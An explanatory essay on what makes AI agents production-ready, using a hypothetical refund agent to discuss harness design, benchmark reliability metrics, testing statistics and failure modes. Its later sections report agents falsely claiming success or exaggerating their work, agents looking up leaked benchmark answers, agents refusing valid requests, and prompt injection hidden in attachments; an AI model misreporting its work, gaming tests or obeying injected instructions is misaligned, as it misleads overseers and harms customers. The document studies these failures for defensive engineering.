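# Production Readiness of AI Systems Beyond Benchmark Scores

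## What makes an AI system production-ready rather than a prototype?

An AI system is in production when real users rely on it, with real data, and its errors have consequences. It is production-ready when the people responsible for it have enough evidence to justify running it for a stated job at a stated level of risk. A prototype only shows that a system can do the job at all, usually on examples its builders picked. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, allows a fairer comparison between systems. But its tasks are rarely the same as the job, and its score doesn't show who can stop the system or undo its mistakes.

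The difference matters most for agents, which are AI systems in which a model, usually a large language model, chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. An agent that misreads an order number may go on to pay the wrong person, whereas a chatbot would only produce a wrong sentence.

In a hypothetical case, a retailer receives 2,000 refund requests a day and wants an agent to handle them. The agent can look up orders, issue refunds and send email, and it may refund up to $100 without human approval.

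### How an agent works

The model only produces text. The software around it, known as the harness, runs the model's loop, supplies its tools and stores its state. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out this loop for OpenAI's coding agent, and the refund agent would go through the same steps:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's message, which reports a broken kettle.
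2. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request that the harness carry out an action. Here it requests the customer's order.
3. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the prompt: one kettle, $42, delivered on Tuesday.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which now requests a refund of $42 and, after the payment system confirms it, an email to the customer.
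5. When the model returns a message with no tool call, the loop ends.

A run is one such attempt from start to finish. Because the model proposes actions and the harness executes them, software can block a refund after the model requests it but before it is paid. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the harness's ordinary functions, along with selecting what the model sees, controlling retries and stopping, saving state, and enforcing permissions and budgets.

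A closing message such as "Your refund is on its way" shows that the loop has ended, but not that any money has moved. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure clean completion separately from task success, since a run can finish normally without solving the task or end abnormally after solving it.

### From demonstration to production

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that production agents do not get well-formed inputs, working tools or a patient observer who will restart the process when it gets stuck. Builders of prototypes tend to assume all three.

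When a prototype goes into production, its inputs change first. Customers leave out the order number, or complain about two orders in one email. Some messages may contain a prompt injection, which Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes as malicious instructions hidden in content that the agent has to process. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their core business. The requests were loosely worded, with unstated constraints and information scattered across several documents. The best combination of model and agent product tested, using models from early 2026, scored 64.41 out of 100.

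A production system also acts with real permissions. A demonstration can run on a copy of the order database with a dummy payment account, but in production the same tool call moves real money. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *How to Build Reliable AI Agent Systems for Production*, Jones describes a customer-service agent that relies on a support ticket with a typo and changes the shipping address on account 132 instead of account 123. The customer database reports success because the update was valid and the software had no way to check which account the customer meant. This is a silent failure, a wrong result that raises no error. Silent failures can be hard to trace in long runs because their effects may appear much later. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) notes that a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50.

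Errors that are too rare to show up in a demonstration can happen every day in production. Suppose the refund agent mishandles one request in a hundred, and that the errors are independent. A demonstration of 20 requests would show no mistakes about 82% of the time (0.99 to the power of 20). At 2,000 requests a day, the same error rate produces about 20 mistakes daily, most of them with nobody watching.

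The system also keeps changing after release, as vendors replace models, developers revise the harness, and customers' habits shift. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies with AI products and found that 63% had low confidence that model updates improved those products. About a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria. The sample is small, but it suggests that many teams cannot tell whether their earlier evidence still holds.

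Finally, the systems that an AI system depends on sometimes fail, and few demonstrations include these failures. The payment service might accept a refund and then time out before confirming it. If the harness treats the timeout as a failure and tries again, it will pay the customer twice.

### Where readiness reviews come from

Software companies faced many of these problems before they had agents. In 2004, Google staffed a small full-time team to help new products launch quickly without crashing or taking down other products, according to its *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*. The team's consulting sessions became formal "Production Reviews". Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from about 2005, covers traffic estimates, monitoring, staged releases, third-party systems, and what to do if a supporting server fails. The team tried to keep the list short by requiring a justification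 for every question, ideally a past launch disaster.

A related process, the Production Readiness Review, determined whether Google's site reliability engineers, the staff who keep services working, would accept responsibility for a service. Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* explains that they first examined the service's architecture, monitoring, emergency response, capacity, performance and handling of changes. These reviews usually came after launch, when design faults were hard to fix, so Google later brought the engineers in at the design stage. Reviewers judged readiness against each service's own reliability needs, and many services did not need high reliability.

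Machine learning made production readiness harder to assess, because a trained model's behaviour depends on data as well as code. The ML Test Score, a rubric published by Google engineers in 2017, extended readiness reviews to both. The model was still usually a static component that turned one input into one output, so developers could check it against a fixed dataset. El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that agents don't fit this approach. An agent takes many steps, changes its surroundings, and may act differently when it receives the same request twice. Evaluators therefore have to test whether it behaves correctly over time and within its constraints, and a single correct answer is weak evidence that it does.

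Huo and colleagues offer a checklist for agents that covers the period from before release to long afterwards. They advise teams to record each run's steps, set acceptance criteria over many runs, decide which actions need human review and prepare to roll the system back to an earlier state. Much of this would have been familiar to Google's launch engineers.

### A property of the whole system and its job

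Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment it runs in. A well-trained model offers limited protection if one of the other parts is badly set up. For example, if a refund tool accepts any amount, a single misreading by the model can cost thousands of dollars. Having the tool reject refunds above $100 unless a human approves them limits that loss to $100 without changing the model.

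The benchmark evidence for the whole-system view is mixed. Lu and colleagues found that one model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 64.41 in one agent product and 53.45 in another, and concluded that the software around the model, or harness, matters as much as the choice of model. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models through three harnesses and, as a control, repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard coding tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, and so did simply rerunning the same setup. Some harnesses did make a real difference, but the direction depended on the model. One harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led a rival by 14 with another. Liu and Han also calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a gap of a dozen points only about half the time. The 11-point gap that Lu and colleagues found, on 94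 tasks, may therefore be partly due to chance.

Harnesses have a clearer effect on cost and on how agents fail. In Liu and Han's runs, the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models and three to four times as much with another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that each of three harnesses had its own pattern of failures, which recurred with both models tested.

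A better argument than one based on scores for judging the whole system is that the checks that stop a wrong refund, the records that reveal it and the procedures that reverse it all lie outside the model. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) makes this point in proposing a readiness score, the ProofAgent Index, and ties readiness to a defined scope and level of risk. Evidence that the refund agent can handle refunds for $42 kettles does not show that it is ready to approve $5,000 refunds or close accounts. Scores also vary widely by job within a single benchmark, with averages in *AlphaEval* ranging from 62.0 for technology research to 30.0 for human resources.

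### Five demands

There is no agreed standard for when an agent is ready. Huo and colleagues report that testers have no widely accepted measure of whether they have tested an agent enough. El Filali and Bedar observe that European law and US federal guidance both call for evaluation but do not define what counts as sufficient.

The published checklists do overlap, though, and five requirements cover most of what they share. The refund prototype shows why each is needed. It has a capable model, a prompt containing the refund policy, three working tools and a successful demonstration on a few dozen sample requests. The table lists what it still lacks.

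| Demand | Meaning | What the refund prototype lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable performance | The system does its stated job consistently, copes with odd inputs and fails in predictable ways | Repeated runs of the same requests, and tests with missing order numbers, hostile messages and payment timeouts |
| Traceability | Staff can link an outcome to the inputs, versions, permissions and steps that produced it | A lasting record of each run |
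| Enforced rules | Software outside the model checks each proposed action before it takes effect | Any check on the $100 limit, which exists only as a sentence in the prompt |
| Containment | A wrong action can do only limited harm before someone notices | A cap on total refunds, a gradual release and a switch that stops payments |
| Recovery | Staff can stop the system, repair the damage and learn from the failure | A rehearsed way to find and reverse mistaken refunds |

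The lack of enforcement for the $100 limit is the easiest gap to overlook, because the prototype may well stay within the limit throughout the demonstration. An instruction in a prompt influences the model but does not guarantee compliance. The Agentic AI Foundation's guide recommends that the model propose an action and a separate policy service decide whether to allow it. The demands also depend on one another. For example, staff need the records that traceability requires to find a mistaken refund and reverse it.

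### The cost of being careful

Meeting all five demands takes time, and many errors cost little. If the refund agent makes 20 mistakes a day at $30 each, the retailer loses $600 a day, which it may reasonably prefer to months of delay while staff answer 2,000 requests a day by hand. Google's history gives some support to this concern about delay. Under its original readiness review, taking on a service required two or three engineers and typically lasted two or three quarters. By 2009 the difficulty of launching even a small service at Google was legendary. The company also found that engineers sidestep a process they consider too burdensome, leaving the organisation with paperwork that doesn't protect it.

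The usual reply is that the demands should scale with risk and autonomy. Google used an almost trivial checklist for launches that added no new server programs and raised traffic by less than 10%. By 2008, these low-risk launches made up 30% of reviews. Google later built standard safeguards into shared software, after which a single engineer could usually take on a service in one quarter. Teams that build agents seem to take a similar approach by limiting autonomy. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) reports that 68% of production agents in Pan and colleagues' 2025 survey ran at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. A version of the refund agent that only drafts replies for a clerk to check could go into use with modest testing and a simple log.

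The reply is persuasive for that version. For the agent that pays customers directly, the objection assumes that errors stay small and separate. Errors cost little partly because someone has capped them. Without a cap, a faulty update could affect every request in a day, and 2,000 wrongful refunds of $100 would cost $200,000.

Matching the requirements to the risk also requires a workable test of what counts as low risk, and Google's does not transfer well. A one-line change to the refund agent's prompt needs no new server program and adds no traffic, but it could alter every decision the agent makes. A better starting point is probably what the agent has permission to spend, send or delete.

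## Why can a system with high benchmark scores still be unreliable?

A benchmark score is usually the share of test tasks that a system completes correctly. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably the system performs, and two systems with the same score can differ widely in all three. Leaked answers and faulty grading can also make the score wrong. Even an accurate score only describes performance on the test tasks, which may differ from the tasks the system handles in production.

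### What an average leaves out

Suppose that three versions of the refund agent each score 90% on the same benchmark, but with their failures spread differently.

| How the failures are spread | Average success | At least one success in eight attempts (pass@8) | Eight successes in eight attempts (pass^8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | about 100% | 43% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 80% of the time | 90% | about 100% | 58% |
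| Nine tasks in ten always succeed, one in ten always fails | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The last column shows pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. For a task with success rate p, pass^k is p to the power of k, and the benchmark reports the average over all tasks. If every task has a 90% success rate, pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%. If half the tasks always succeed and the other half succeed 80% of the time, the average success rate is still 90%, but pass^8 is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8^8, or about 58%. An average of 90% is compatible with any pass^8 between 43% and 90%, so readers can't calculate pass^8 from the average alone.

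If the benchmark matched the retailer's traffic, all three versions would mishandle about 200 of the 2,000 daily requests, but some versions' failures would be easier for the retailer to handle. If every failure involved an order paid for with a gift card, staff could take those orders and leave the rest to the agent. If every request had a one-in-ten chance of failing, staff could not single out the requests likely to fail, and customers with identical cases would get different answers.

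To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If a system succeeds in five of six runs of a task, five of the 15 possible groups of four runs contain only successes, so the estimated pass^4 for that task is one third.

The measure falls as k grows for any agent whose results vary, so a score means little unless k is stated. It also cannot distinguish an inconsistent system from one that is consistently wrong. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about medical records, points out this problem and therefore also reports how often every attempt reaches the same verdict, right or wrong.

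Accuracy is a reasonable rough guide to reliability. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares models on differently worded versions of the same questions, and finds that ranking them by accuracy gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the share of questions they answer reliably. But models with similar accuracy can differ more in reliability. On a set of school mathematics problems, four models within 2.8 points of each other in accuracy differed by up to 11.1 points in the share they answered reliably. Companies choosing between leading models often compare accuracy scores this close.

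### The Princeton reliability study

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure these differences in agents. They started with industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated reliability as more than average performance. They found four recurring concerns and turned them into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

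| Dimension | Metric | How the team calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average number of edits that turn one run's sequence into another's, as a share of the longer sequence |
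| | Resources | Falls towards 0 as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Prompts | The same ratio when the instructions have new wording but the same meaning |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
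| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the tasks with a violation, where low counts 0.25, medium 0.5 and high 1 |

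Under the outcome formula, an agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1, and so does an agent that fails all five. Four successes in five give (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36, and three give 0.04. The team deliberately counted repeated failure as consistent in order to measure reliability separately from accuracy. Over many runs, the three refund agents above would score 0.64, 0.68 and 1.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because averaging it with the rest could hide rare but catastrophic failures. They calculate safety as 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, adds two dimensions for systems that act on their surroundings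 or keep memories: whether people can recover from the systems' failures and whether they can govern the systems.

The team tested agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 GAIA tasks are general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In the τ-bench tasks, the agent handles customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds in a simulated database. The agent succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state. The team used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

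Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions, with the model's randomness setting at zero where possible. Further runs included reworded instructions, deliberate tool failures or changed data formats. After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

The 15 models came from OpenAI (GPT and o1), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude), which released them between March 2024 and May 2026:

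- **2024:** Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o1
- **2025:** Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5, and two versions of GPT-5.2, one of them with medium reasoning
- **2026:** Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash

### What improved and what did not

Accuracy rose steadily over these two years of releases, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

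Consistency was one of the weak points. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the team attributes to larger models having more ways of attempting a task. On the leaderboard of Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent succeeds on 16.7% of tasks but scores 0.80 for consistency, presumably because it keeps failing the same tasks.

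Twelve of the 15 agents on the leaderboard kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy when tools failed. Rewording the instructions lowered accuracy more, with robustness scores ranging from 0.76 to 0.96. For a retailer, a customer's phrasing could therefore matter more than a brief outage of the order database.

The fault result may be too favourable, however. According to the study's pseudocode, the test software selected one call in five for a fault, then retried it up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. The agent would have seen a failure in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). *Claw-Eval* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which up to 60% of calls to simulated services returned an error or stalled for a few seconds. As that rate rose from zero, the chance of at least one success in three attempts hardly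 changed, but the chance of success in all three (pass^3) fell sharply. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, with a pass^3 of 56.5% at the highest rate.

The predictability results were mixed. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, so newer agents' confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that is right 70% of the time could be perfectly calibrated by reporting 70% confidence on every task, which wouldn't show anyone which tasks to check. Discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates the tasks an agent gets right from those it gets wrong, has stagnated or worsened on GAIA. It has generally improved on τ-bench, but for most models, setting aside the least confident answers still worked no better than setting aside answers at random. Having the refund agent pass a case to a clerk whenever its confidence is low would therefore be a weak safeguard.

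Newer models also broke far fewer rules, and most of the remaining violations were of low or medium severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The combined safety score can understate these problems. One agent on the leaderboard scores 0.97 for safety but breaks a rule in 6% of tasks. At the retailer's volume, that rate would produce 120 violations a day.

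### The correction and the criticisms

The study's preprint had a mistake in its formula for outcome consistency. The formula divided the variance between runs by the largest variance possible at that success rate, but it used sample variance, which is meant for estimating the variance of a wider population. With five runs, this overstated the spread by a factor of 5/4. Any task with mixed results therefore scored 1 − 1.25, or −0.25, which the software raised to zero. As a result, an agent that succeeded four times in five got the same score as one that succeeded twice in five.

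Four readers independently reported the mistake, and the team replaced the formula with (2p − 1)². The new formula describes only the runs that took place. With five runs per task, even an agent that succeeded or failed at random with equal probability would score 0.2 on average, so low scores look slightly better than they should. The final version also added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The main finding still held after these changes. The new models were clearly more accurate, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

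A review posted on PREreview praised the preprint's framework but questioned how it combines the metrics. Equal weights don't suit every use, since a bank would care much more about rule-breaking than about varying costs. The metrics may also overlap, so the total could count the same property twice. The reviewer had doubts about relying on agents' self-reported confidence and on a language model to judge harm, and noted that both benchmarks are general-purpose.

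The rewording test has a weakness too, because some of the apparent sensitivity to wording could come from small changes in meaning. In one published example, "3 checked bags" became three bags, though that example came from a stronger setting than the one used for the main results.

A more basic objection is that reliability may simply follow accuracy. The leaderboard gives this some support, as the four most accurate agents also have the four highest reliability scores. Part of the link comes from how reliability is calculated. An agent that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.75, while one that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% gets about 0.95. Neither agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures. If a third of the reliability score tends to rise with accuracy, the small overall gains are even less impressive.

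Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be reliable, but argue that current agents are far from perfect. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, a blog post on the preprint, that unsupervised high-stakes work requires 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They also say that they could be wrong. A straight-line projection of the trend at the time put full reliability about three years away, though they expect each further tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

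*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, tested five agents, based on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, on reproducing the results of scientific papers from their code. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent. But the agents succeeded in 93% of runs while reporting an average confidence of only 32.1%, and none could distinguish its successes from its failures better than chance. Most agents had been badly overconfident on τ-bench, so whether agents are overconfident or underconfident seems to depend on the task and the set-up.

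### Humanity's First Exam

The Princeton tests do not cover the newest models, but Google's benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) does. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following an altered version of a well-known riddle. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

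The strictest measure, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly on four attempts each, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries but averaged 85.8% on this measure. Differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on family pass^4 (63.0% against 92.4%).

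On average, about half of the drop comes from questions that a model always gets wrong and about half from questions it gets right only some of the time, but the split differs by model. GPT-6.2 Astra gets at least one of four attempts right on 97.9% of questions and all four right on 97.5%, so when it fails, it is almost always on the same few questions. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model tested, the figures are 83.6% and 52.6%. Repeating a question would therefore expose many of Flash-Lite's errors but very few of Astra's.

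Correct answers to similar questions did not reliably predict a correct answer either. When a leading model made any mistake in a family of four variants, it usually went wrong on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. A team that tests one wording of each refund request could miss such failures. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) similarly found that accuracy across all paraphrases of a question was lower than accuracy on the original wording, although the gap between what models could answer and what they answered reliably was narrower for the strongest models.

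Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to fix them. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high improved its family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. A refund agent that judges photographs of broken kettles would need separate vision tests.

These figures are not error rates for everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in their trial group had failed. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the selection is less unfair to those models, but the questions are still not typical. The exam also doesn't show that people are more consistent, because Kelly and colleagues did not ask them to repeat the test. People answering one question from each family,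 without tools, were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' single-try scores.

### Leaked answers and weak graders

All of these measures assume that a correct answer shows the ability to do the task. While checking their GAIA set-up, the Princeton team found three ways in which an agent could get the answers without doing the work:

- The harness passed the agent one field from each task file, but the agent could also open the folder containing the whole file, which included the correct answer.
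- The file paths of attachments contained the name "GAIA", so an agent could work out which benchmark it was facing.
- Copies of the benchmark were available online, and in many cases agents with web access went straight to them.

The team removed the answers from the files and the benchmark's name from the paths, and blocked the main sites hosting copies. Such leaks can raise consistency as well as accuracy, because an agent that looks up an answer is likely to get it right every time. The check also revealed faults that had lowered scores. For example, the agent failed every task with an Excel file because a software component was missing.

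Developers can cause a milder form of leakage without noticing. If they adjust the refund agent's prompt until the agent passes a fixed set of 200 requests, its score on those requests will overstate how well it handles new ones. Nadgir and colleagues describe the same risk for public benchmarks, where developers tune prompts, time limits and error handling to the failures they see.

Grading errors can raise or lower scores. When the Princeton team compared all 50 airline tasks with the 26 sound ones, accuracy was much higher on the sound tasks, and calibration improved the most. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), addressed to the US standards agency, explains that an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably change, which makes sense because an agent graded against a wrong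 key tends to fail every time.

Some benchmark faults become visible only once agents are good enough to reach them. Nadgir and colleagues reviewed CORE-Bench Hard, a 45-task benchmark on which the best agents scored near the maximum. They found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the result from a file that already contained it.

Graders need testing too, whether they are people or models. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examined 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 gave no figure for how well graders agreed with one another. Raw agreement can also mislead. If 68% of an agent's runs deserve a pass, a grader that passes everything will agree with a human expert 68% of the time and catch no failures.

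### How much testing a rare failure needs

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly points out that an agent with no successes in its test runs gets an estimated success rate of zero, but its true rate may be higher.

It is possible to calculate how high the failure rate could still be. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

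(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

| Independent runs with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this would allow at 2,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 60 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.2 |

Showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, far more than most agent benchmarks contain. One agent in Nadgir and colleagues' study solved all 39 tasks of the corrected CORE-Bench, but the 95% interval for its success rate, which they calculated by a slightly different method, still extended down to 91%.

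An agent usually has to be much better than the target to pass such a test. If its true failure rate were 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance would be 74%. An agent that fails once can still meet the target, but the number of runs required rises to about 4,750.

The runs also have to be independent, and repeated tests often are not. Running 100 requests 30 times each gives 3,000 runs but only 100 different situations. If every run succeeds, the agent is probably dependable on those 100 requests, but up to 3% of requests in wider traffic could still fail every time. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors in Google's exam were on questions it consistently got wrong, so more repeats would have revealed little.

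The bound covers only the failures the grader can detect. A grader that misses half of them doubles the bound to 6/n. Graders are most likely to miss silent failures, which look like successes. A new model or prompt also makes the earlier runs weaker evidence, and a cautious team would restart the count from zero.

### When real traffic differs from the tests

The 3/n bound applies only to the mix of requests that the test cases came from. Suppose that 90% of refund requests are simple, with a failure rate of 0.1%, and 10% depend on a photograph, with a failure rate of 5%. The agent would fail about 12 times a day. If requests with photographs rose to 40% of the total after a holiday sale, it would fail about 41 times a day, even though the agent had not changed. The old average failure rate would then be wrong, but separate rates for the two kinds of request would still be useful.

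Separate rates don't help with requests that the tests never included. If the retailer starts selling furniture, 3,000 clean runs on kitchen appliances give no statistical guarantee that the agent will correctly handle a sofa that arrives in three deliveries. Customers may also adapt to the agent. Once someone shares a wording that produces undeserved refunds, a failure that was rare in testing can become common within hours. The Princeton metrics do not cover this case because the study excluded deliberate attacks.

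Traditional reliability engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under conditions stated in advance. Rabanser and colleagues explain that they could not apply this definition to agents in general because it requires an agreed meaning of failure, a known distribution of demands and fixed operating conditions. A general agent may encounter almost any web page, tool or instruction. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that evaluators should therefore judge reliability for particular users and conditions of use, and that a benchmark score measures something else.

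Good performance does sometimes carry over to new tasks. Nadgir and colleagues built a second set of 19 tasks, mostly from fields the original benchmark had not covered, such as physics and engineering. The best agents again scored near the maximum. But with so few tasks, the 95% interval for even a perfect score extended down to 83%.

Reliability is easier to test when a system has a narrow job. A retailer, for example, can test a refund system on a random sample of the past year's requests, including badly written ones, and check each result against the refund the customer was due. The resulting bound on its error rate would hold for last year's customers, and a fresh sample each month would show whether this year's are different.

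## How do AI systems fail in real use?

A failure mode is a distinct way a system can go wrong. Two refund agents with the same error rate may need different safeguards if one mostly misreads requests and the other mostly confirms refunds it never issued. Whether a failure is silent also matters, because an error nobody notices can repeat for weeks.

### Failure modes by origin

| Where it arises | Failure mode | How it shows itself in the refund agent | Silent? |
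|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | Misread task | The agent refunds a whole order when the customer returned one item | Usually |
| Model's output | Wrong or invented facts | It quotes a 60-day return period that the policy does not contain | Usually |
| Tool call | Wrong tool or argument | A malformed order number produces an error, but a valid number for the wrong order produces a payment | If the tool accepts the call |
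| Access settings | Excess permission | Nothing shows until the agent uses access it never needed, for example to delete an account | Until the agent uses it |
| Harness loop | Endless loop | The agent repeats one lookup while time and cost rise | Rarely |
| Closing message | False report of success | The customer gets a confirmation, but the payment system has no refund | Yes |
| Later changes | Drift after a model or data change | The share of approved requests shifts, though each decision looks normal | Yes |
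| Retrieved text | Hostile instructions | The agent follows a command hidden in an attachment and pays an ineligible claim | Usually |
| Other agents | Errors passed on | A payment agent acts on another agent's wrong finding that an item is damaged | Usually |

The categories overlap in practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes cascades in which a tool error leads to faulty reasoning as the agent tries to recover, and then to an endless loop. It also notes that an agent can lose part of a long conversation or refuse a valid request.

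Drift can occur without any change to the agent. If the retailer's warehouse started recording partial deliveries as "delivered", the agent would turn down customers whose parcels were incomplete, and its reasons would look sound to anyone reading a single case.

False reports of success are especially troublesome because the agent's own message hides the failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer it had processed a $686 refund when the database had no record of one. On a set of tasks involving personal apps, false reports made up 75.8% of failures, not of all runs, among agent designs that explicitly signal completion. Easier tasks had higher rates of false success, as agents claimed to have finished after little exploration.

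Coding agents also overstate their work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified inaccurate claims in agents' reports and found that 235 of them, or 69.3%, exaggerated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had put its changes on a different branch from the one the requested update was tracking. The tests did not check whether the changes were on the right branch.

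Training may encourage AI agents to overclaim. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that if graders reward work that looks finished, an agent may score lower for frankly reporting partial work than for falsely claiming completion. The study did not test whether such grading causes overclaiming.

Silent failures can last a long time even in monitored systems. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents 22 of them in a single production agent system. All the system's detectors showed normal operation, and the failures were discovered hours to months later. The study recommends that every incident report state how long the failure stayed silent and who noticed it.

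### Failures in teams of agents

Some systems divide a job among several agents. The retailer might have one agent read the request, another check the policy and a third make the payment. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, produced the best-known classification of how such teams fail. Their dataset contains 1,642 traces, or records of runs, from seven multi-agent frameworks. They defined 14 failure modes in three categories:

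- Specification problems include ignoring the requirements of the task or role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history and not recognising when to stop.
- Misalignment between agents includes restarting a conversation, failing to ask for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and acting against one's own stated reasoning.
- Verification problems are stopping too early, checking too little and checking incorrectly.

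The team measured agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Human raters reached 0.88, and a language model acting as judge reached 0.77 against people. Both figures are high, but the hand-labelled set contains only 19 traces. Three people labelled them over several rounds and revised the list of failure modes from 18 to 14. The language model then labelled the full dataset. The kappa of 0.88 therefore shows that trained people can apply the final definitions consistently, but it is weaker evidence that the dataset's counts are right.

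Later studies give more reason for caution, because both human and AI evaluators disagreed about agent runs. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts labelled 100 multi-agent runs under a shared guideline, and their agreement on one dimension was low (kappa = 0.398). *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) asked several OpenAI models to find the step where each of 47 runs went wrong. One group of models tended to pick early steps and another tended to pick late ones. Agreement among closely related models therefore overstates their reliability.

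The frequencies that Cemri and colleagues reported are mostly of historical interest because they come from GPT-4o and other models of that period or earlier. The categories have lasted better, and other researchers use them as a shared vocabulary. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring framework, maps attacks made through hostile text to these categories and finds that an attack can appear as ignored task requirements or as drifting off the task. Staff who read only the symptoms could mistake the attack for an ordinary error.

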